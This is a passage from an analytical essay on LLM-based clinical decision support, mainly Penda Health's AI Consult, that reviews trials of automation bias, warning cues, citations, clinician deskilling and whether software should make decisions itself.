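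The scores are averages over all six cases, so they don't show how much each wrong recommendation lowered performance. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole 14-point gap came from the other three, where the loss averaged about 28 points per case. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), which would fit good results on some cases and poor results on others. But the planted errors could also have lowered scores on the cases with sound advice, because a physician who spotted one might have stopped trusting the good advice too, or spent so long on the flawed cases that too little time was left for the rest.

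The 14-point gap measures the effect of getting wrong LLM advice in half the cases instead of LLM advice with no planted errors. It doesn't measure the harm of giving physicians an LLM, because the trial had no group that worked without AI. Physicians who got the flawed advice might have scored higher or lower than 73.3% on their own.

Half is also far more than the 7.8% of visits with harmful advice in the 2024 review at Penda. If wrong advice lowered the score on each affected case by 28 points, then at Penda's rate it would lower the average score by only about two points. Still, each error may do more damage when errors are rare, because a physician who has seen few mistakes has less reason to look for them.

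Physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all of them had it. Sheikh and Alizai co-authored a later trial of a warning cue, which also included only AI-trained physicians.

### What would they have done alone?

Other experiments did include people working without AI. AuntMinnieEurope reports on one in which Jabbour and colleagues tested an AI model for medical images. According to McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without the AI, 2.9 points higher with a standard model, and 11.3 points lower with a systematically biased one. Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

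As a rough estimate, if clinicians gained 2.9 points of accuracy from ordinary advice and lost 11.3 from biased advice, a tool that mixed the two would lower accuracy once more than about a fifth of its advice was biased. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment with 223 health professionals that found a similar pattern. Correct AI advice improved accuracy a great deal, while wrong advice lowered it below the starting level.

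In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw GPT-4's advice with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone, even though they sometimes followed its wrong advice. The smaller gains with the brief answer (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) could be due to chance. Part of the step-by-step advantage may have come from better answers, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases in that format and 75% in the brief one. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

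The Spanish study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) has the most useful design for judging acceptance. Thirteen family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it ran in the background and showed the doctor nothing, much like Penda's shadow mode.

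Doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 55.8% of consultations when they could see the suggestion, and in 38.8% when it was hidden from them. By these estimates, about 70% of the apparent acceptance would have happened without the doctor seeing the suggestion. The 17-point difference may reflect overreliance, but there were too few consultations to rule out chance.

Doctors and software can easily make the same mistake when they work from the same information. The Spanish assistant's only input was the conversation, so it usually had no information about symptoms the doctor didn't ask about. AI Consult also depends on the clinician's notes, so some of the harmful advice that Penda's clinicians "followed" probably matched what they already thought.

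Overall, the Spanish doctors did better with the assistant. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The comparison favors the tool because the doctors couldn't look anything up in either condition and the cases were deliberately hard. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

There is less evidence from live care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, compared physicians' notes from visits with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling which visits had involved PreA, and the researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians weren't copying its assessments. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the method could easily miss a physician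 who adopted one bad suggestion in fifty. If the notes really were the same, the chatbot's good advice can't have changed them much either.

### When the tool sees no problem

All of these experiments concern advice that the clinician can see and weigh. A safety net such as AI Consult also affects clinicians when it finds nothing wrong. A clinician could easily read its green checkmark as approval of the plan.

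Korom and colleagues compared the last colour in each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings of the record:

| Share of visits with an error | Last response red | Last response yellow | Last response green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For diagnosis and treatment, errors were about twice as common after red as after green, but physicians still found an error in one in five green diagnoses and one in three green treatment plans. The colours were almost uninformative for investigations.

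The widths of the published intervals imply that about 40% of the rated visits ended green for diagnosis, meaning the tool flagged no remaining concerns. Those visits would account for more than a quarter of all diagnostic errors. The share for treatment errors was smaller, roughly one in nine, because fewer visits ended green for treatment.

Green checkmarks may have falsely reassured many clinicians, but the table doesn't prove that they reassured any. A clinician who misses a diagnosis and then sees a green checkmark would often have missed it without the checkmark. The figures also include the comparison group, whose colours were generated in shadow mode and never shown to them, so couldn't have reassured them. Some of the errors may be doubtful too, because the physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained one.

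The same problem appears in individual cases in Penda's patient safety reports. In three reports from the group with the tool, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative. One involved a child wrongly diagnosed with peptic ulcer, another a drug that should not be used in the first three months of pregnancy, and the third a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, that the clinician missed. Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool did not actively cause harm in these cases because it did not change the course of the visit. But false reassurance would also leave the visit unchanged, because it causes harm by keeping a clinician from rechecking a decision. To tell whether that happened, one would need to know whether the clinician would have rechecked the decision without the tool, for example the choice of drug for the pregnant patient.

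Researchers could use shadow mode to estimate this across many visits. They could compare the final error rates of clinicians who saw the checkmark with those of clinicians who didn't, using only visits in which the tool's first response to the diagnosis was green. If clinicians who saw the checkmark left more errors in the record, the checkmark would be a likely cause.

Using the last response instead would distort the comparison. Clinicians with the tool turn some red responses green by changing the record, so their visits that end green include some that started red, which have no counterpart in the other group. The first response is also an imperfect starting point, because alerts about the vital signs or notes may already have changed what the clinician wrote. The comparison would also miss clinicians who take less care from the outset because they expect a check. Clinicians with AI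 Consult triggered fewer red responses as the study went on, which is evidence against a general decline in care, but that count leaves out mistakes the tool doesn't recognise.

The existing physician ratings could probably reveal only a large effect. About 1,200 of the rated visits seem to have ended green for diagnosis. If a similar number started green and those visits split evenly between the groups, the comparison could reliably detect a difference of six or seven percentage points, such as 17% against 24%. LLM raters could rate many more visits at little cost, but the errors of interest are those GPT-4o missed, and another OpenAI model might miss them too.

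## Can design get good advice accepted and bad advice rejected?

Managers and designers can get clinicians to follow more of a tool's advice, as Penda did within weeks. It is harder to get them to follow more of the good advice without also following more of the bad. The little evidence that any design achieves this comes from experiments with written cases.

### Good advice that goes unused

*A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers a period when AI Consult still ran only when clinicians clicked on it. They used it in 21.7% of 258,106 consultations at Penda between February and October 2024, though the share rose from 4% to 47% over the period. They decided whether to use it partly based on how complex the case seemed. The study concludes that overconfidence tends to leave on-request tools underused. A clinician who is wrongly sure that a child has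 a simple cold won't ask for a second opinion, even though this is the kind of visit where one would help most.

Clinicians who did ask the tool often didn't act on its answer. In interviews and focus groups, Penda's staff largely believed and valued the tool's responses, and 99.5% of the feedback they left on its guidance was positive. But in the safety review of visits from the same year, clinicians acted on only about a quarter of the advice that would have reduced a risk. Outright distrust is therefore unlikely to be the main reason, although clinicians left feedback in only 31% of cases, and those who doubted the tool may not have left any. Clinicians may also agree with a suggestion but not want to change a plan they have already made.

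Version 2 checks visits automatically, but good advice can still go unused. During the 2025 study, Penda received seven patient safety reports from the group with the tool. Korom and colleagues judged that in three of them, a red or yellow alert would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. In one of the three, an infant with vomiting, fever and a low oxygen level died. The tool had produced several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on screen, so the clinician may never have seen them.

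Older prescribing software had the same problem. Doctors have long overridden drug alerts, including relevant ones, but wrong alerts also do damage when doctors follow them. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. Making alerts harder to ignore would lead doctors to follow more of the relevant ones, but also more of the wrong ones.

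### Pressure and discrimination

To see when that trade is worth making, suppose a tool gives 1,000 warnings. Following a correct warning removes an error, and following a wrong one adds an error. At first, clinicians follow 50% of the correct warnings and 40% of the wrong ones.

Managers could then press clinicians to comply, which raises the share of correct warnings they follow from 50% to 80% and the share of wrong ones from 40% to 70%. Or a better design could improve discrimination, clinicians' ability to tell correct warnings from wrong ones, so that they follow 80% of the correct warnings but still only 40% of the wrong ones. The table shows the errors removed minus the errors introduced, with each introduced error weighted by its seriousness relative to a removed one.

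| Share of warnings that are wrong, and weight of an introduced error | At first | With pressure | With better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, equally serious | 455 | 725 | 740 |
| 5% wrong, 30 times as serious | −125 | −290 | 160 |
| 30% wrong, equally serious | 230 | 350 | 440 |
| 30% wrong, five times as serious | −250 | −490 | −40 |

In the first row, clinicians initially follow 475 of the 950 correct warnings and 20 of the 50 wrong ones, a net of 455. Pressure raises that number almost as much as better discrimination does, because there are so few wrong warnings to follow. In the second row, the tool is wrong just as rarely, but pressure more than doubles the net harm.

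If pressure raises clinicians' acceptance of correct and wrong warnings by the same number of percentage points, it does net harm once the share of warnings that are wrong exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *s*), where *s* is the seriousness of an introduced error relative to a removed one. This threshold is 50% when the errors are equally serious and about 17% when introduced errors are five times as serious. In the 2025 trial at Penda, physicians rated 4.2% of red responses as unsafe. At that rate, introduced errors would have to be more than about 23 times as serious as removed ones for pressure to do net harm.

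A ratio of 23 is plausible. By the estimates from Kano, leaving a child in septic shock without the right antibiotics causes nearly 50,000 times as much loss of healthy life as giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic. If most correct warnings stop needless antibiotics, one wrong warning that stops a vital antibiotic could do more harm than all of them prevent. But correct warnings can also prevent deaths, as the alerts about the infant's oxygen might have done.

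Some alerts should probably be harder to dismiss than others. If the advice is mistaken, rechecking a child's oxygen level wastes a minute or two, but stopping a drug could do far more harm, so an alert that recommends stopping one should be easier to dismiss.

Pressure to follow warnings is also riskier for clinicians who already use the tool well. Suppose 10% of warnings are wrong, and a skilled clinician follows 95% of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. If pressure leads her to follow every warning, then for every 1,000 warnings she removes 45 more errors but introduces 50 more.

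### What Penda's coaching changed

At the start of the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult left 35% to 40% of visits in red, about the same as clinicians without it. After Penda fixed the software and began coaching and ranking clinicians, the rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4.3% to 12.7%, though coaching may not be the only cause.

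Clinicians resolved more red responses. Nobody measured whether they also followed more of the wrong ones, because the physicians in this study rated whole visits rather than individual alerts.

The study would probably have missed such an effect anyway. Suppose 40 of every 100 visits start with a red response and 4.2% of those responses are unsafe, as in the later trial, which gives about 1.7 unsafe responses. If the coaching raised the share of these that clinicians followed from 60% to 90%, it would have added about half an error per 100 visits. The tool and the coaching together removed about seven treatment errors per 100 visits, so the coaching probably did more good than harm at Penda, unless the errors it added were much more serious than those removed.

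The left-in-red rate can't show whether a particular clinician is accepting the right advice. The clinician at the tenth percentile, who left fewer visits in red than about 90% of colleagues, went from 20% at the start of the study to 0% at the end. A clinician with the tool handled about 31 visits a week during the main period and, on the same assumptions as before, would get an unsafe red response about once every two weeks. A clinician may have a single week at 0% without doing anything wrong. But one who stayed at 0% for months would almost certainly have followed some bad advice, or edited the notes until the alert cleared, and would still rank at the top.

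The clinicians with the highest rates improved at first and then worsened. Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged from the tool, but some may have had good reasons for refusing its advice. Physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits where the last treatment response was red. Those ratings are unreliable for any single visit, but they suggest that a fair number of the refusals counted against clinicians were harmless or correct.

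A better measure would credit clinicians for both correct refusals and correct acceptances, but wrong alerts are rare. At a rate of 4.2%, a reviewer would have to read about 24 red responses to find one unsafe one, and scoring each clinician fairly would require several unsafe ones. It would take less work to test this skill in training, using written cases that include some deliberately wrong alerts. Penda's training sessions could feature clinicians who were right to refuse a red alert as well as those who acted on one.

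### A warning light on the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried directly to help physicians tell good advice from bad. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. As in the 2025 trial of automation bias, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The new element was a warning cue, shown to one randomly chosen group. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then rated the particular recommendation with a number and a traffic light.

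Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a design can make wrong advice less damaging, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the trial is reported in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The physicians saw both parts of the cue together, so the trial can't show which part helped.

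The abstract gives a single average for all six cases, not separate results for the flawed and sound recommendations. The separate results matter for a clinic, where wrong advice is much rarer than in the trial. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, the cue raised scores on those by about 15 points and did no harm on the others. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would produce almost the same average. The cue could cause such a loss by making physicians doubt good advice.

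If only 7.8% of cases were flawed, as in Penda's 2024 review, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.2 points, and the second would lower it by about 3. The same trial result could therefore mean that the cue would help or harm in practice.

The colours may not separate good advice from bad very sharply either. In the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences describes a plan to get a confidence score for each recommendation from three LLMs and average the scores. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, a recommendation with three scores of 99% would get an orange light, and so would one with scores of 100%, 100% and 60%. A clinician would want to know that the models disagreed in the second case, but the colour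 wouldn't show it.

The three raters were to be Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also supplied the recommendations. This may not have mattered much in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 could recognise a mistake that it would not have made itself. In a clinic, the mistakes would be its own, and it might rate them as highly as its correct advice.

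Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. If each of the three misses one wrong recommendation in five, all three will miss the same one less than 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always miss the same ones. Three models that failed to allow for Nairobi's altitude, as AI Consult once did, could all endorse a false alarm about a patient's oxygen level. A reassuring light would then make a clinician more likely to accept the false alarm.

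A stronger test would use errors that the advising model made by itself, leave that model out of the ratings, and report how often the light was red for good advice.

A clinic that wanted to add such a cue to AI Consult would also need different colours from the trial's. The trial used red to mark doubtful advice, but AI Consult already uses it to warn that the clinician's plan may be dangerous and that the clinician should take the advice seriously.

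### Who should go first?

A safety net comments only after the clinician has written something down. This order seems safer than showing the AI's answer first, because the clinician has to think about the case before seeing any advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The trial randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see the AI's analysis before giving their own, or to answer first and then revise. In both groups, the AI also compared the two analyses and commented on each diagnosis.

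The average score was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (interval 1.1 to 16). Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing any AI output.

Everett and colleagues didn't deliberately include any wrong advice, and the AI scored 87% by itself. When the advice is usually better than the physician's own answer, the order that leads physicians to follow more of it will tend to produce better results. The trial therefore can't show which order protects physicians better when the advice is wrong, or that the AI should always go first.

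For physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's response and fell in 12. The same comparison can't be made for the other group, because those physicians had no earlier answer.

When physicians answered first, their answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answers and produce an independent list. A second opinion influenced by the first is less likely to catch its mistakes, and agreement between the two gives the physician false confidence.

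AI Consult is exposed to this problem because its diagnosis check receives the clinician's diagnosis along with the rest of the record. Penda could instead ask the model for its own diagnosis before sending the clinician's, and compare the two. Withholding the clinician's diagnosis should work better than telling the model to ignore it. Each check would then need a second request to the model, which would cost little but might slow down the response. The model still wouldn't be fully independent, because clinicians who suspect an illness tend to ask about and record the symptoms that fit it.

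### Does it help to show the evidence?

Another approach is to explain the tool's advice so that clinicians can check it. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues is more encouraging, but less so than some accounts suggest. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a brief answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2). LMU, the Munich university where some of the researchers work, said in a summary that the reasoning also made physicians more likely to recognise errors. This is true compared with a ranked list of diagnoses, but radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw the brief answer.

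The effect of an explanation may depend on how much the reader already knows. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. For lay people, LLM explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians did not show this pattern. Penda's clinical officers have much more training than lay people but less than physicians, so neither result clearly applies to them.

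Citations ought to help more than explanations, because a clinician can compare the source with the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from an LLM tool called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

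The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. By the published counts, CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases, so in the other six the physicians seem to have dropped a right answer that CORA agreed with. The study had no group without CORA, so a second look at the questions may explain part of the improvement and some of those six reversals.

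Chanda and colleagues then looked only at questions where either the physician or CORA was right and the other was wrong. This gives the two shares from the worked example:

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician judged at least one citation supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Physician judged no citation supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

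Acceptance of both good and bad advice was higher when a citation looked supportive, much as it would be under pressure. The gap between the shares of good and bad advice accepted was smaller when a citation looked supportive (12 points) than when none did (26 points).

Relying on the citations still seems to have helped overall. If physicians had been as sceptical of the supported answers as they were of the unsupported ones, they would have missed about 52 corrections and avoided about 13 harmful changes. By this estimate, the extra trust did more good than harm unless each harmful change did about four times as much harm as each correction did good. One reason is that CORA was right more often, though not always, when its citations looked supportive.

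These figures can't establish that the citations caused the physicians to change their answers. The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. The results for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. An experiment could test for a causal effect by randomly pairing both right and wrong answers with good citations, irrelevant ones or none.

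Chanda and colleagues suspect that the physicians mistook passages on the right topic for passages that proved the answer. They suggest labelling each passage as one or the other, although software that gets the answer wrong could also get the label wrong. When the clinician planned to give metronidazole to the child with diarrhoea, a guideline passage stating that the drug has no role in uncomplicated gastroenteritis would have helped the clinician judge the alert. A passage about the correct dose of metronidazole would not have helped the clinician decide whether to stop the drug, even though it was on the right topic.

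## Does the tool build or erode clinicians' own skill?

Citations and warning lights help only a clinician who knows enough medicine to use them. To reject a bad suggestion, the clinician has to see why it doesn't fit the patient. Months of using a tool could strengthen that ability through constant feedback, or weaken it by giving the clinician less practice at catching mistakes alone.

Clinicians who lost skill would make more wrong decisions before seeing the tool's advice, and become worse at telling its good advice from its bad advice. The tool could hide this loss. In the earlier invented example, a tool reduced errors from 300 to 228 per 1,000 decisions. If clinicians' skills slipped until they got 350 decisions wrong before seeing the advice, and they responded to it as before, about 259 errors would remain. An audit of final records would still show fewer errors than before the tool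 arrived, but the same clinicians would make 350 errors per 1,000 decisions when the software was down.

### Fewer red alerts at the first check

The best evidence that clinicians learn from the tool is that those who used it at Penda began to set off fewer red alerts. Korom and colleagues counted the visits in which the tool's first response was red in at least one category. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of such visits fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% at the end. Among those without it, for whom the software recorded its responses without showing them, the share stayed between 45% and 50%.

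Penda reworded its instructions to the model during the first month, and the mix of illnesses may have changed between January and April. Both are unlikely explanations, because either change should have affected the comparison group too.

Clinicians could also plausibly learn from the tool in this setting. Agweyu and colleagues note that clinical officers often face difficult decisions with no senior colleague to consult. AI Consult gives a reason with each alert, and one clinician wrote that the tool had "made me be thoughtful on prescriptions". But some clinicians may have learned more from Penda's coaching, which only the group with the tool received, than from the software.

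For treatment alone, the share of visits whose first response was red fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians avoided one important initial treatment error for every seven to ten patients. This overstates the benefit because it assumes that every avoided red response was an avoided error. In the physicians' ratings, treatment errors were less common when the last response was yellow or green than when it was red, but they were still far from rare. If the colour of the first response indicates errors about as well as the colour of the last, the true figure is closer to one error avoided for every 20 to 70 patients.

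### Learning medicine or learning the model

A fall in red alerts could also mean that clinicians learned to write notes that don't trigger them. Suppose a clinician notices that recording a cough without a respiratory rate triggers a red alert. She may then avoid the alert by counting the patient's breaths, which is better care, or by making up a plausible number.

She may also have learned to finish one field before clicking on another, to keep the software from checking a half-written note. Clinicians in the comparison group never saw the pop-ups and had no reason to do this, so unfinished notes may account for some of their red first responses.

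Korom and colleagues analysed history and treatment separately, and red responses fell even in the history checks alone. The fall therefore can't all have come from history alerts improving diagnoses and treatments later in the same visit. But the analysis doesn't rule out that clinicians were wording their notes to avoid alerts, because the history is where they can most easily do that by adding words.

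The fall also appeared in the treatment checks, where wording matters less. If the tool flags antibiotics for colds, the surest way to avoid the alert is not to prescribe them. However, the treatment check comes last, and by then a clinician with the tool may have seen feedback on four other parts of the record. An alert that prompts the clinician to correct the diagnosis can lead to a better first prescription even if the clinician learns nothing lasting. Clinicians also acted on more alerts once the coaching began, so this effect would have grown over time. Neither explanation alone easily accounts for both results, but the two together could.

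There is a small reason to doubt that longer notes alone reduced red responses. In the comparison group, the median note grew from about 400 to 490 characters during the study, almost as much as the growth from 500 to 600 in the group with the tool, but the comparison group's red responses did not fall. However, clinicians who saw the alerts may have been better at choosing what to add.

The later trial offers some support for the explanation that clinicians had mainly learned to write better notes. Reviewers preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool, but the trial did not find that those clinicians were better at deciding when a patient with a fever needed an antibiotic. The antibiotic comparison was too small to rule out an improvement.

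Penda could study this further with data it already has. The software stores what it sends to the model at each check, so physicians could rate the treatment plans written before the tool commented. If these first plans improved over the study only among clinicians with the tool, that would strengthen the case that clinicians were learning from it. Physicians might still favour fuller notes, but they would be less likely than the model to score plans higher for phrases that clinicians had picked up from its alerts.

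Clinicians may also have learned some wrong lessons. A clinician who stops prescribing a suitable drug because it always triggers an alert will also get fewer red responses. Most of the lessons were probably sound, since few of the red responses reviewed in the trial were unsafe, but clinicians have many chances to learn a mistake that the model makes repeatedly.

### The evidence from colonoscopy

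The main evidence for skill erosion comes from image-based AI, not an LLM. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied software that marks possible polyps on screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

Four centres in Poland introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

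The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer.

| | Examinations | Adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, with the software off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, with the software on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

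Detection in unassisted examinations fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

Because this was a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

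Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which could greatly affect detection. She also thinks differences between the patients probably remained after adjustment, and she is unsure whether the trial randomly assigned all of the later unassisted patients to go without AI.

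The last row of the table adds to these doubts. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. Trials generally find that such software raises detection, so if doctors had only become worse at working alone, we would expect the assisted examinations to have held up better. A change in the patients would lower detection both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues favour a different explanation, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made doctors worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison.

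Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues use the same argument to play down the chance that the doctors' skills changed for reasons unrelated to AI. A lapse in attention fits the timing better than lost ability. It might also be easier to reverse, since doctors could start looking carefully again without retraining.

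Other research hasn't settled the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review with searches up to August 2026, has nine main studies, of which only the Polish study measures whether doctors keep their skills. It concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm might be. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal".

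Even if AI did cause the drop in Poland, a safety-net tool like AI Consult may be less likely to erode skill. The colonoscopy software points to a polyp while the doctor is still looking, so it does part of the search. AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already written, so the clinician still practises making each decision. Rechecking their own work is probably the habit clinicians are most at risk of losing.

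### Clinicians who are still learning

Trainees face a different risk because they may never develop the skill. A newly qualified clinical officer who has always worked with AI Consult may never have had to notice a missing test without its help.

Several recent studies give LLMs to medical students, but many measure how students perform with the LLM, not what they can do later without it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which LLM help improved students' reasoning, but the trial used only three cases, all with fairly typical features. In Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, 41 final-year students worked through 18 video-based trauma scenarios in teams, some with ChatGPT and some without. The researchers randomised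 teams of four to six students, so the trial compares at most ten teams. Neither trial's design can show whether students become dependent on the LLM.

Other studies address skill more directly by testing what students learned. *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students* (Kalam, Masoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week randomised trial comparing ChatGPT with ordinary study materials. But the trial measured short-term academic performance, which is quite different from judging advice about a patient.

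*Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking* is more relevant. Students practised on patients simulated by an LLM, then took a history from a real person playing a patient. Of the 168 students, 120 volunteered for the practice and 48 did not. The researchers matched 40 from each group on other characteristics, but the volunteers may still have been keener to learn.

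The feedback in *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* is more like a safety net's because it follows the student's own attempt. At the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, 61 students received about a page of LLM feedback after each of nine simulated cases, and 54 did the same cases without it. Students were grouped by training hospital, so better teaching at one hospital could be mistaken for an effect of the feedback. The feedback also came after practice cases, when no patient depended on the answer and nobody could use the LLM as a substitute for checking.

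### Taking the tool away at random

The most direct way to find out how a tool affects clinicians' skill is to take it away. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work for periods with and without AI. For a tool like AI Consult, a network of clinics could randomly divide its clinicians into three groups. One would work without the tool throughout. The other two would use it for at least six months, and then one of those two would work without it for two months.

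The key comparison is between the clinicians who lost the tool and those who never had it. Both groups would be working unassisted in the same weeks, so a disruption like the one in Poland would affect both. If the former users made fewer errors, they had learned something lasting from the tool, and if they made more, it had eroded their skill. Extra errors that faded after a week or two would suggest that they had got out of the habit of checking, whereas a lasting increase would suggest that they had lost knowledge.

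Red responses in shadow mode would be a poor main measure, because former users might still be tailoring what they write to the model. Researchers could instead send in actors trained to present a particular illness. The researchers would then know the right decision and could see what the clinician asked and examined. They could also give clinicians written cases with some deliberately wrong alerts, to test whether months of using the tool had changed the clinicians' ability to reject bad advice.

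Such a trial would need about 1,500 visits per group to detect a change of five percentage points in the rate of treatment errors, if physicians rating ordinary visits found these errors in 57% of them, as in the 2025 study. Allowing for differences between clinicians would raise that number, and Penda has only a little over 100 clinical officers to divide among the groups.

Penda may already have accidentally run a rough test of how the tool affects clinicians' own skill. The later trial started within days of the 2025 study's end and used a new random assignment, and many of the same clinicians must have taken part in both. If the second assignment was independent of the first, about half of the trial's control group had just lost the tool after up to 11 weeks of use, while the other half had gone without it.

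Comparing the two halves of the control group would take little work, but it could reveal only a large effect. Reviewers rated 2,000 records in the trial. If 1,000 of them came from the control group, each half of the group would supply about 500, and the smallest detectable difference would be roughly nine percentage points at best. Eleven weeks is also a short exposure, and many of these clinicians had used the on-request version in 2024.

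The overlap could also have affected the trial's main result. The trial's estimate of the tool's benefit would be too low if former users in the control group kept what they had learned, or too high if they had become careless.

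## Would it be safer to let the system decide?

A safety net can prevent an error only if the clinician acts on its warning. Among the red responses that doctors reviewed in the 2025 trial, clinicians had rejected outright 17 that were unsafe and 206 that were definitely or mostly safe, or about 12 safe responses for each unsafe one.

A system that made the decisions itself would have acted on all of that advice. Counting only the recommendations that clinicians rejected outright, patients would have been better off unless the average unsafe recommendation did more than 12 times as much harm as the average sound one did good. But AI Consult comments on a plan a clinician has already made, so these figures can't show how well the model would make the plan itself.

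### The argument for takeover

Suppose software proposes a decision and a clinician can change it. The clinician's changes reduce errors only if more of them correct a wrong decision than spoil a right one.

If the model is wrong 10% of the time and the clinician fixes half of its mistakes, the review increases total errors when the clinician wrongly changes more than 5.6% of the model's correct proposals. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, the limit falls to about 1%. Clinicians therefore have to be more selective about overruling models as the models improve. If a model alone makes fewer errors than clinicians who use it, the clinicians' changes must add more errors than they remove.

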